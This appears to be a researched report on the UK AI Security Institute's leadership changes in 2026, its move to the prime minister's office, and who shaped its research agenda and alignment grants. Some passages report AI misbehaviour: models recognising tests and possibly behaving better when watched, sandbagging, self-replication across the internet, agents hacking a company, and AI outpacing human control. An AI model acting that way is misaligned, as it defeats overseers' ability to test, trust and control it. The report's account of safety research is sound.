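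The government never said whether the three security officials held their seats personally or because of their jobs. If the seats came with the jobs, a new director of GCHQ would automatically take Keast-Butler's place on the board. If not, AISI might need another way to get advice from the agency's leadership once she left GCHQ.

AISI's website is the only evidence that the board still existed in 2026, and there is no public record of it ever meeting. The institute may still consult Bengio and some of the others individually. It also needs the board less than it did in 2023, when the taskforce had few staff and was still getting to know the security agencies. In March 2026 Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that AISI worked with the national security community and government experts, which it could do without a board. Until AISI publishes a current member list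 or the date of a recent meeting, there is no good reason to assume that the board is active.

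## The 2026 redesign: two equal leaders

In June 2026 AISI had an interim director, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, was about to leave. It advertised for a permanent director and a Chief Research Officer, a new post, to run the institute together. The job advertisements are the clearest public account of how the government meant to divide authority at the top of AISI.

### Who would lead on what

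The director would lead on policy, national security and operations, and the Chief Research Officer would lead on scientific direction, technical capability and research impact. The AI Security Institute's advertisement for the director called them "equal co-leaders", jointly responsible for its strategy, delivery and reputation. Its advertisement for the Chief Research Officer used "co-leader" but left out "equal".

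The plan gave scientific leadership a higher rank. Irving and Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had held senior posts under the director. The Chief Research Officer would "own the institute's technical vision" and make "high stakes decisions about technical focus areas", according to the AI Security Institute's job advertisement. If new models suddenly became much better at designing viruses, for example, the Chief Research Officer could presumably assign more researchers to biology. The director would make sure they had the money, security arrangements and help from other agencies.

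The two roles overlapped more in work outside the institute. Both leaders would advise ministers, represent Britain abroad and deal with AI companies. The director would set Britain's aims for international cooperation on AI safety, but the Chief Research Officer would also help to shape other countries' approach to it.

### Equal rank, unequal terms

| | Director | Chief Research Officer |
|---|---|---|
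| Salary | £100,000 to £162,500 | £230,000 to £240,000 |
| Employer's pension contribution on the lowest salary | £28,970 | £66,631 |
| Expected minimum time in post | Three years | One year |
| Working pattern | Full time | Flexible |
| Nationality | British and Irish citizens, and some Commonwealth, European and Turkish nationals | The same groups, with a possible alternative route for others |
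| Vetting | Security check, the usual level for regular access to secret material | Baseline checks, plus any further vetting the role needed |
| Essential experience | A record of leading a complex, high-profile organisation | A significant body of original research in frontier AI |

The lowest salary for the Chief Research Officer was £67,500 more than the highest for the director. The director's pay looks normal for that civil service grade, whereas AISI had to compete with AI companies for a leading researcher. A director who started on £100,000 would also have earned less than some of the institute's researchers, who were paid up to £145,000. Civil servants are used to pay rising with seniority, so the two leaders might have had to remind people that they were equals.

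The director's longer expected stay would have been an advantage. One year is about the minimum that AISI asked of its research directors, and it makes the job possible for someone on leave from a university or a company. But a director who stayed for three years might have worked with two or three Chief Research Officers. If the two leaders disagreed about a long research programme, the director could sometimes have waited for the next Chief Research Officer. AISI described both periods as expectations that would not form part of the contract.

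The nationality rules reflect the likely candidates, since many of the best-known AI researchers are American or work in the United States. AISI told applicants that it might be able to appoint someone who did not meet the normal rules, but that getting approval could delay their start. It made no such offer for the director, who would lead the institute's work with the national security community and advise on highly sensitive matters.

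AISI also expected each leader to understand something of the other's work. The director had to understand AI well or be able to learn about it quickly. The Chief Research Officer would "likely" have led large technical programmes, and had to be good at building organisations and attracting talent. Scientists who lead large teams at AI companies do much the same, though it is a lot to ask of a researcher who might stay for only a year.

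### If they disagreed

Neither advertisement had a rule for settling disagreements between the two leaders. If the Chief Research Officer wanted to double the size of a team and the director thought AISI could not afford it, the decision would be about science but also about public money, which the director had to look after. Researchers might also want to publish a new way of getting past a model's safeguards that the director thought hackers would use. Publishing would increase the impact of the research, which was the Chief Research Officer's responsibility, but the director was responsible for the risk to national security.

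If the co-leaders could not agree, they would presumably have gone first to Ollie Ilott, and then to the permanent secretary or a minister. Ilott, AISI's founding director, was by then the director general responsible for it at DSIT. His office was the contact for both vacancies, and he held an online information session for each job on 9 and 10 June.

This could have given Ilott more influence over AISI. A single director can settle an argument between a scientist and an official inside the institute, but two equal leaders who disagree have to compromise or ask someone above them to decide. They would have had good reason to compromise, since constantly asking their boss to intervene would make both look bad. A lot would have depended on whether they got on. The published selection process included an exercise with AISI's staff, but no meeting between the candidates for the two jobs.

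### The move to the prime minister's office

Andy Burnham became prime minister in the week of 23 July (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026). He broke up DSIT, that referee's department, before the government had announced either appointment, and created the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (OPMC). According to the technology news site The Stack, the new office contains Downing Street, a second prime ministerial office in Manchester called No.10 North, and the parts of the Cabinet Office that serve the prime minister and his ministers.

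The government mentioned AISI's move to OPMC in one sentence of its 24 July announcement. It did not explain the move or say whether it would keep the plan for two equal leaders.

Most of the announcement was about the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, which runs the government's wider AI strategy. Lord Vallance chairs the taskforce, reporting directly to Burnham, and would also chair a project to develop the area between Oxford and Cambridge. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, would "lead" the taskforce and attend Cabinet, according to *AI to power change at the heart of government*. On 10 August, Civil Service World reported that Ilott would lead it too. Presumably Narayan provides the political leadership and Ilott runs the staff.

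The arrangement resembles AISI's in 2023, when Ian Hogarth was an outside chair with direct access to the prime minister and Ilott managed the civil servants. Ilott has therefore done this job before, though on a much narrower subject.

It is less clear who now manages AISI's director. DSIT's permanent secretary and the Technology Secretary were at the top of the old chain of command, and both posts disappeared with the department. Ilott, the director's former manager, has a new job, and the government has not published a new chain of command.

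Ilott may still be in charge of AISI. His duties in June included overseeing the institute, according to London Tech Week, and he now works in the office responsible for it. Narayan has also continued to answer questions about AI safety. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to him on 4 September to ask whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough after OpenAI's agents hacked another company.

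On the other hand, the July announcement gave the taskforce no authority over the institute, and the two have different purposes. An official responsible for getting hospitals and schools to use AI might not welcome a report that the newest models are unsafe, though Ilott already had to balance growth and safety at DSIT. AISI's director appeared at the October hearing on AI safety with Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, so Little may now be responsible for the institute's money. Neither arrangement is certain because no organisation chart has been published.

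The main benefit of the move for AISI was probably access to the prime minister, because its director no longer belonged to a department that had to compete with others for his attention. But the institute may find it harder to appear independent. It now belongs to the office that serves the prime minister, who also wants companies to invest in Britain, and it would be very close to the people with the most to lose if its findings embarrassed the government.

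### De Zoete and Burnikell

AISI announced two new leaders in August, but it had advertised only one of their jobs in June. Henry de Zoete became director, replacing Adam Beaumont, who returned to GCHQ. Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer.

De Zoete had led the effort to set up the institute while he was Rishi Sunak's AI adviser, and had helped negotiate international agreements on AI safety. This prepared him well for the half of the director's job that involved ministers and other governments. He had less recorded experience of national security, which Beaumont knew best. He had run businesses, including Look After My Bills, which moved households to cheaper energy deals, but there is no record of him managing an organisation with 200 staff.

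He was also an unusual choice for a Labour government. He had been digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, and an adviser to the Conservative minister Michael Gove, as Trendall reported. One Labour government hired him in March 2026 to attract technology investment, and another made him director five months later. Josh Simons, a Labour MP who had recently been a minister, welcomed the first appointment.

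His investments could be a bigger problem. De Zoete has invested in more than a hundred start-ups, according to his official biography, *Henry De Zoete*. The biography does not name them, so it is unclear whether any are AI companies or depend on companies whose models AISI tests. DSIT made Hogarth give up his investment in Anthropic. The case for similar rules is stronger for a director, who, unlike Hogarth, manages the staff.

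Burnikell was new to his post but had worked at AISI since it was a taskforce, although UKTN wrote that both men would "join the organisation". He entered government through an internship for students from poorer backgrounds and then the Fast Stream, the civil service's graduate programme. Before working on AI, he helped with Homes for Ukraine, which found housing for people who had fled the war, according to *Nate Burnikell*. He also worked on the COVID-19 Taskforce, where Ilott had led the strategy team, so the two may have known each other before AISI existed.

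The June plan did not include a chief strategy officer. The director and the Chief Research Officer were supposed to share responsibility for strategy, and the government has not explained how much of it Burnikell has taken over.

### No Chief Research Officer on record

By early December 2026 there was no public record of anyone becoming Chief Research Officer, and AISI had not said that it had given up looking.

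Burnikell does not seem to be doing the job under another title. He has plenty of experience managing research, but his official biography lists no research of his own, and AISI required a record of original contributions to frontier AI. If it had dropped that requirement, it probably would not have needed to offer £230,000.

The simplest explanation is that AISI did not find the right person. It wanted a leading researcher who could manage a large organisation and get along with ministers, and who would accept much less than an AI company would pay. Few people fit that description, and Irving's new organisation was trying to hire some of them.

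The change of government probably made hiring harder. Candidates had applied to DSIT, which ministers abolished within weeks. AISI had agreed its more flexible hiring rules with the Civil Service Commission while it was part of DSIT, and may have needed new approvals after it moved. A candidate who accepted the job in July could still have been waiting for a visa or security clearance in December.

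Burnham's ministers may also have dropped the plan. A new director might prefer a chief scientist who works for him, and a new government does not have to keep its predecessor's organisation chart. In October the institute's job board had eight entries, including an invitation to possible research directors but nothing for a Chief Research Officer. This is only weak evidence that the plan was dropped, because the institute had originally advertised the post elsewhere.

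De Zoete had no scientific counterpart of equal rank during his first months as director. Leung stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September, and Irving had already announced that he was leaving. De Zoete could now decide on his own any dispute between scientists and officials that would have gone to two co-leaders.

### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November, AISI sent Burnham a letter about AI systems that help build their successors. On its website, AISI said the letter came from "AISI's Directors", de Zoete and Burnikell.

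The two officials warned that AI seemed to be speeding up its own development. They also considered whether it would eventually be able to build better AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, but they did not know. According to the transcript of Burnham's evidence that Byrne published, they believed that, unless something changed, AI might improve too quickly for people to supervise and control it. They called both judgements highly uncertain.

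Their evidence came from AISI's tests and from the companies, according to a summary on a German blog, ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026). It included Anthropic's estimate that AI led 26% of the company's research and development, up from less than 1% in February. So many AI agents were working inside Anthropic that people could check only a tiny part of what its monitoring system flagged. OpenAI's latest model usually recognised AISI's tests as tests, even though the testers had tried to disguise them. A model may behave better when it knows it is being watched, which makes reassuring results harder to trust.

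The letter also described a problem with AISI's own methods. Companies may use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and during those months the models help to build the next generation. A test shortly before release would come too late to catch a problem during that internal use.

AISI's figures also showed that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling in less than five months by February 2026, down from eight, and that the strongest models released since then were improving even faster (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*).

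Under the June plan, the Chief Research Officer would have been an obvious person to send a letter like this, because the job included being one of the government's main sources of scientific judgement on frontier AI. Instead, a career civil servant and an entrepreneur who had become a policy adviser sent it. AISI's researchers must have supplied most of the evidence, and there is no sign that the two men got it wrong. But neither was a scientist whom Burnham, or a sceptical AI company, could question about the technical details.

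### One director or two?

The plural "Directors" could mean that AISI now has two equal leaders, with the second responsible for strategy instead of science. Burnikell's place beside de Zoete on an important letter supports this. Burnikell also helped to run the research teams and knows much more about their daily work than de Zoete does, so it would make sense for de Zoete to share authority with him.

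But "director" is also a civil service grade, and an institute can have several people at that grade with only one of them in charge. Burnikell had been a deputy director before his promotion. The word may refer to his rank, or it may be shorthand for two people with different titles. The government's biographies call de Zoete "the Director" and Burnikell the chief strategy officer, and, judging by the programme, AISI sent only de Zoete to the October hearing.

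The titles are better evidence than one line on a website, so probably de Zoete is in charge and Burnikell is his closest colleague. Even if they are equals, the arrangement differs from the one AISI advertised, which was meant to give a leading scientist the same authority as the person in charge of policy and operations.

### From the letter to new work

The day after he received the letter, Burnham read from it to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of House of Commons committees. He set out four principles for an international agreement: human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks and the use of AI for good. He said his intervention had come partly from AISI and partly from conversations with other leaders and the AI companies.

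AISI had probably been briefing Downing Street for some time, and its letter probably put that advice in a form Burnham could publish rather than changing his mind overnight. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, and he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before AISI wrote to him, according to the Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Four principles and a plan for a new Cabinet committee would also have been difficult to prepare in a day.

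Burnham also expanded AISI's work by offering its expertise to other countries and to AI companies that wanted independent tests of their models. The Budget had provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, improving cyber defences and protecting public services, though the Prime Minister's Office did not say how much of this would go to AISI.

The most urgent task was to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. In June, AISI had planned for a director to negotiate with other governments and a Chief Research Officer to make sure the science was right. De Zoete had negotiated at two AI summits and could deal with other governments himself, but he would have to rely on the institute's researchers for the science, and they still had no confirmed leader.

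## Who set the research direction

AISI's research direction is its choice of which risks to study, which teams to create and where to put staff and money. Several of its leaders have been credited with setting that direction. There is enough evidence to test those claims for four decisions: the focus on frontier risks in September 2023, the renaming in February 2025, the research agenda of May 2025, and the creation of an alignment team with its own grants programme.

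Different people may have proposed, approved, announced and carried out each decision. The person who announced it is usually the easiest to identify but may have had the least to do with the idea. For example, a minister may announce a plan that a scientist wrote months earlier. The scientists who carry out the research may also spend years on a subject that a minister chose.

A document from the time, such as a minister's letter, is the best evidence of who approved something. A participant's account may explain where an idea came from, but people tend to remember their own part best. An inference from someone's job or the order of events is weaker than either. Official biographies are reliable about which posts someone held, but their claims about influence are no more reliable than a participant's account.

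### Frontier risks first

In 2023, the AI Security Institute's predecessor was a taskforce with three jobs: safety research, finding new uses for AI in public services, and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities. On 7 September it added "Frontier" to its name and put safety research first. In its first progress report, Hogarth said this was because of the risks from more capable models.

The taskforce kept its other two jobs that day. BusinessCloud reported that the taskforce would build up its work on them "in the coming months". Eight weeks later, DSIT made safety the new institute's only job.

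By then the taskforce's hiring had made any other outcome unlikely. It had recruited people with experience at DeepMind and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, and was looking mainly for researchers who wanted to assess technical risks. One of its early partners was the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, and none of the partners it named in September specialised in public services.

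Hogarth wrote that the prime minister had given the taskforce its mission of building a team to evaluate risk at the frontier of AI. The order of events supports his account, although a chair has good reason to credit the prime minister. AI companies had promised the taskforce access to their models before the government announced Hogarth's appointment, so safety testing was already part of the plan. Hogarth probably needed little persuading, since he had written publicly about the danger of human extinction from AI.

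Nitarshan Rajkumar, the department's first frontier AI researcher, may also have shaped the decision. Hogarth credited him with influencing many of Britain's efforts to invest in frontier AI safety. UKTN reported that when Rajkumar left government in 2024, Matt Clifford said few people deserved more credit for the state's growing expertise in AI. Both men were praising a colleague, and neither said that Rajkumar had proposed narrowing the taskforce's work.

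Sunak and his Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, had authority over the mission, because Hogarth could not redirect a team that spent DSIT's money. Yarin Gal and David Krueger, the first two academics to join, helped build the research team, while Ollie Ilott ran the civil service side.

### A new name

There is much better evidence for who changed the institute's name. Kyle (2025) told Parliament in a written statement on 24 February, "I am renaming our AI Safety Institute". His letter to a parliamentary committee the same day is the clearest public evidence of a minister directing AISI's research. In it, he wrote that he had "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from, "open or closed", and that he had launched a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the department responsible for policing.

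The order to test every kind of model was not entirely new, since DSIT had told the institute in 2023 to consider open-source systems. Kyle may also have wanted to send a political message. In his statement he praised American companies for taking security seriously, then said AISI had to examine all models regardless of country of origin. He probably had Chinese models in mind.

Kyle also ruled out two subjects, bias and freedom of speech. He said other DSIT programmes would deal with bias, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias and discrimination in AI. DSIT had not listed freedom of speech among the institute's priorities in 2023, so ruling it out probably stopped little or no work. Kyle may have mentioned it to reassure people who suspected that a government AI institute would police opinions.

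It is less clear whether the new name changed anything. In the UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change" but that it would have a "renewed focus". Hogarth said in the same release that the institute had focused on security "from the start".

Critics thought the government was abandoning part of its earlier programme. *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quoted Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation that works to make data and AI benefit society. Birtwhistle called protecting national security an essential duty and welcomed action on crime, but he was "deeply concerned" that ministers had explicitly removed bias from AISI's scope. He feared that the institute might now study a much narrower set of risks, and said the government still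 needed to understand AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment.

The institute's founding document supports part of each account. Misuse came first among its testing priorities, so security had been important from the start. But effects on society, including discrimination, came second, and DSIT suggested developing techniques to check training data for bias. Hogarth described the institute's most prominent subject as if it were the only one. Kyle removed a subject that DSIT had officially given the institute, and Birtwhistle was right to call that a change.

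They were also using "security" in a new way. In 2023 DSIT defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attack, theft and leaks. In Kyle's announcement it mainly meant protecting the country from people who misused AI, although he also mentioned that models themselves could become dangerous. This wider meaning left room for research on loss of control, even though the name sounded more like policing and defence.

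Both sides claimed public support, but neither cited a survey. Kyle wrote that the change matched what people expected of such an institute, while Birtwhistle called it out of step with what the public wanted.

No public document identifies who suggested the new name to Kyle. The timing suggests that politics played a part. Days earlier Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign an international declaration on AI in Paris, and the government announced the name alongside an agreement with Anthropic to help the economy grow. An institute for national security may have been easier to defend to ministers in London and Washington than one for AI safety in general. That is only an inference, and Kyle gave the simpler reason that the name described the work better.

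### What changed afterwards

Less than three months after its renaming, the AI Security Institute published *Our Research Agenda*, which lists six areas of risk. The agenda is the best evidence of what the renaming changed.

| Subject | Founding document, November 2023 | Research agenda, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and weapons | First of four testing priorities | Two areas: cyber misuse and dual-use science, which covers research that could help or harm people |
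| Other crime | No separate priority | A new area, criminal misuse |
| Loss of human control | One of the four priorities | One area, autonomous systems, with further research on solutions |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Part of the work on misuse and society | One area, human influence |
| Effects on jobs | Not among the effects on society that DSIT listed for testing | Part of a new area, societal resilience |
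| Bias and discrimination | Among the effects on society that DSIT listed for testing | Not among the six areas |

AISI dropped bias from its research, as Kyle had promised, but continued to study AI's effects on society. In 2025 it added societal resilience as a research area. Its researchers planned to track how people and businesses used AI, and to look for problems such as overreliance, unstable markets and threats to the economy from changes in employment. Jobs were one of Birtwhistle's concerns. AISI's list of large-scale risks to society did not include inequality or damage to the environment.

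The human influence team studied ordinary users as well as criminals. In one experiment, a player acting as a detective tried to work out another player's gender in an online chat, without knowing whether that player was telling the truth. An AI system could play either part, so the researchers could compare how well it and a human deceived people and detected deception. The AI Security Institute later published a large study of AI persuasion in the journal *Science*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) listed human influence among the report's main subjects, alongside cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

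The criminal misuse team had begun work by May. AISI and other parts of government wrote requests for help with crimes, such as hiding embezzlement from a company's auditors. The researchers reworded the requests to produce a large set, sent them to several models and had another model judge whether each answer gave substantial help. The test was limited to single text requests, and it measured whether a model would answer, not whether a criminal could make use of the answer.

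The team made slower progress on another subject, AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The government had named this as one of the team's areas of focus in February, but in May the agenda described it as an emerging area that AISI was still exploring.

AISI also did the wider testing that Kyle had ordered. By October 2026 it had compared the hacking abilities of two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of closed models. The Chinese models were four to seven months behind, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI would probably have studied this even without Kyle's order, because powerful open models had become a bigger security problem.

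### The research agenda of 2025

DSIT released the institute's research agenda on 6 May, according to techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). The trade association said the agenda followed a refinement of the institute's mission. The agenda is official, but AISI wrote it as "we", so it is better evidence of the research direction than of which people set it.

AISI gave three main reasons for choosing a research area: the risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, the most advanced AI made it worse, or a government-backed organisation was the best place to work on solutions. Applying these criteria took a lot of judgement. The risk of AI helping people plan a cyberattack on the electricity network would clearly qualify, but the case for studying emotional attachment to chatbots depended on how much harm the researchers expected.

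Ministers could influence those judgements. The AI Security Institute wrote that it had changed its programme in response to new AI capabilities and to "government and international priorities". It also wrote, in its plans for each area, that it might add topics after consulting experts and considering the government's priorities.

Specialists almost certainly worked out the details of the research. For example, the autonomous systems team planned to study sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly in a test. A model might do this when it recognises the test, or it might misbehave only after the date when testing should have ended, or so rarely that a short test would miss it. The team had also built a set of 50 tasks to measure whether AI could copy itself across the internet. A minister could ask AISI to find out whether people might lose control of AI, but is very unlikely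 to have designed this programme.

Some choices in the agenda also predated the document. In March the AI Security Institute's recruitment post *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* had announced vacancies in teams working on safeguards, control and alignment. It explained that AISI had spent the previous year building tests and would now do more to reduce the risks they found. This was arguably a bigger change in the research than the new name, which Kyle had announced at an international conference.

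### The research managers

The boldest claim about who set the institute's strategy concerns Nate Burnikell, one of its less visible leaders. According to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he "set research strategy" as deputy director of the Research Unit and led the research and evaluation teams. The Cabinet Office credited Leung only with helping to build the programme of work, and in *Reflections on AISI* Irving described his own part mostly as advice.

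If the biography is literally true, Burnikell decided the research direction and the scientists advised him. This is plausible, because a deputy director would normally have authority over staff and money, and he had worked on AI safety since 2023. His promotion to chief strategy officer also suggests that his colleagues valued his judgement on strategy.

Research strategy can also mean turning scientists' ideas into posts, budgets and deadlines. This interpretation fits the agenda's technical detail better, and it fits the 2025 job advertisement that described research directors choosing priorities with Irving and Leung. Burnikell probably had the most influence over each team's size, and the scientists probably had the most over what it studied. Nobody has published the dates when he ran the Research Unit, so it is impossible to say which 2024 and 2025 decisions he took part in.

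Other managers ran individual teams. In a job advertisement, the AI Security Institute named Joseph Bloom as leader of its Model Transparency team, with Irving as an adviser. Hilton, who had worked at the Treasury, the Cabinet Office and 80,000 Hours, was head of alignment. Irving is the scientist most closely associated with the institute's alignment research, but Hilton's title suggests Irving did not manage the team day to day. In August 2025 Hilton posted descriptions of the research the new grants would support, so he probably helped decide what the programme should fund.

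### The alignment team and its grants

Irving recalled that when he started in April 2024, most of AISI's technical work was testing. By March 2025 a separate alignment team was hiring. AISI's recruitment post and Irving's account of the Safety Case Team both suggest the idea came from the scientists.

The team's researchers wanted to divide alignment into smaller questions that people in other fields could answer. For example, an economist might study how to give an AI system the right incentives, and a computer scientist how to check its answers. Many such people would never have joined the civil service, so AISI offered them grants to do the research where they already worked. It had already set up the Challenge Fund, which offered academics and non-profits up to £200,000 each.

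The Alignment Project was much bigger, with over £15 million when it began on 30 July 2025, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Researchers could receive up to £1 million each, and Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in computing credits. Other backers included Anthropic, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation.

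Kyle and Irving promoted the project for different reasons. Irving warned that very capable AI could act in ways people were unable to control. Kyle also spoke about safety, but added that the research would help bring growth and better public services. The press release called a lack of trust one of the biggest barriers to using AI.

It is unclear who approved the money or how much came from AISI's own budget. A fund of this size probably needed approval from someone above the director, since DSIT sent its bigger projects to an investment committee. Kyle's announcement shows that ministers supported the plan, but not that they chose it over other research.

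AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Its staff judged each on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and team. They shortlisted 101, which expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed in depth, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Roughly one applicant in 13 received a grant.

A lack of money limited the programme as much as the quality of the proposals did. Irving wrote on social media that he and the Alignment Team had reviewed the applications and found about 100 very promising ones, but were £13 million to £17 million short. AISI later announced another £12 million from new backers, bringing the total to £27 million. OpenAI provided nearly half of the new money, £5.6 million ($7.5 million).

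Four of the project's backers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services) also develop or sell AI. They could have an interest in steering the grants away from research that might embarrass them or lead to expensive new rules, but there is no evidence that they did. OpenAI said it wanted to support independent work outside the leading companies, and AISI's description of the selection process includes no role for the backers.

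The project has its own group of seven expert advisers, separate from AISI's External Advisory Board. AISI wrote that they would guide its "direction and research focus". Yoshua Bengio belongs to both groups, and LawZero, a non-profit he founded, received one of the first grants. AISI did not mention Bengio among the people who assessed proposals, but it also did not say whether he had stayed out of the decision, which it should have disclosed when it announced the grant.

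The programme may have depended heavily on the people who started it. When AISI announced the first grants, it said applications for the next round would open in summer 2026. By the middle of that year, it was telling researchers in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. Irving and several members of the Alignment Team were leaving at about the same time. AISI gave no reason for the change, so a shortage of money could also explain it.

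Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November 2026 that AISI should avoid becoming a research funder because it risked overstretching its technical staff, who were its most important asset. Reviewing 800 applications must have taken the Alignment Team away from its own research, but AISI got 60 projects started, far more than a team of that size could have run itself.

### Ministers, agencies and companies

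Ministers could change AISI's mission, as Sunak's government did in 2023, or remove a subject, as Kyle did in 2025. They seem to have intervened much less in the choice of experiments. Their priorities could still affect researchers' choices, since a team that wanted more money had good reason to choose subjects ministers cared about.

The security agencies influenced the research earlier, before researchers wrote their tests. AISI's cyber team worked with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research to identify the attacks that could do most harm. Its criminal misuse team did the same with the Home Office, police and national security officials. If these partners thought an attack unlikely, AISI would probably spend less time on it. Consulting the agencies was sensible because they knew more about real attackers, but it also gave them a say in what AISI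 treated as dangerous.

It is difficult to judge how much say agencies had in the research direction. AISI left its work on dual-use science out of the agenda, explaining that it could not publish all its methods and aims because the work was sensitive. No public document shows an agency ordering or blocking a project.

Companies decided which unreleased models AISI could test, how early and how deeply. DSIT acknowledged in 2023 that the institute's research would depend on this access. A company could not tell AISI to stop studying a risk, but it could make the work much harder. For example, researchers may need special access to a company's training tools to find out whether someone could retrain its model to ignore its safeguards. AISI can test open-weight models without a company's permission, but these are usually less advanced.

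The American government can also interfere with this access. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked AI companies in September 2026 to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies finished their own reviews. AISI's leaders had no legal powers and could do little except negotiate. AISI regained access after 17 days.

| Decision | Best-supported answer | Best evidence | Still unknown |
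|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier risks first, September 2023 | Rishi Sunak set the aim, and the taskforce built its research around it | Hogarth's account, which the order of events supports | Who first suggested putting the other two jobs aside |
| New name and narrower remit, February 2025 | Peter Kyle | His letter and statement to Parliament | Who suggested the change to him |
| Research agenda, May 2025 | AISI's scientists and research managers, within limits set by ministers | Inference from the agenda's contents and their jobs | How Burnikell, Leung and Irving divided the decisions |
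| Alignment team and grants, 2024–2025 | Irving and his colleagues proposed the work, and Kyle supported the grants | Irving's account, AISI's March 2025 post and the government's announcement | Who approved the money |
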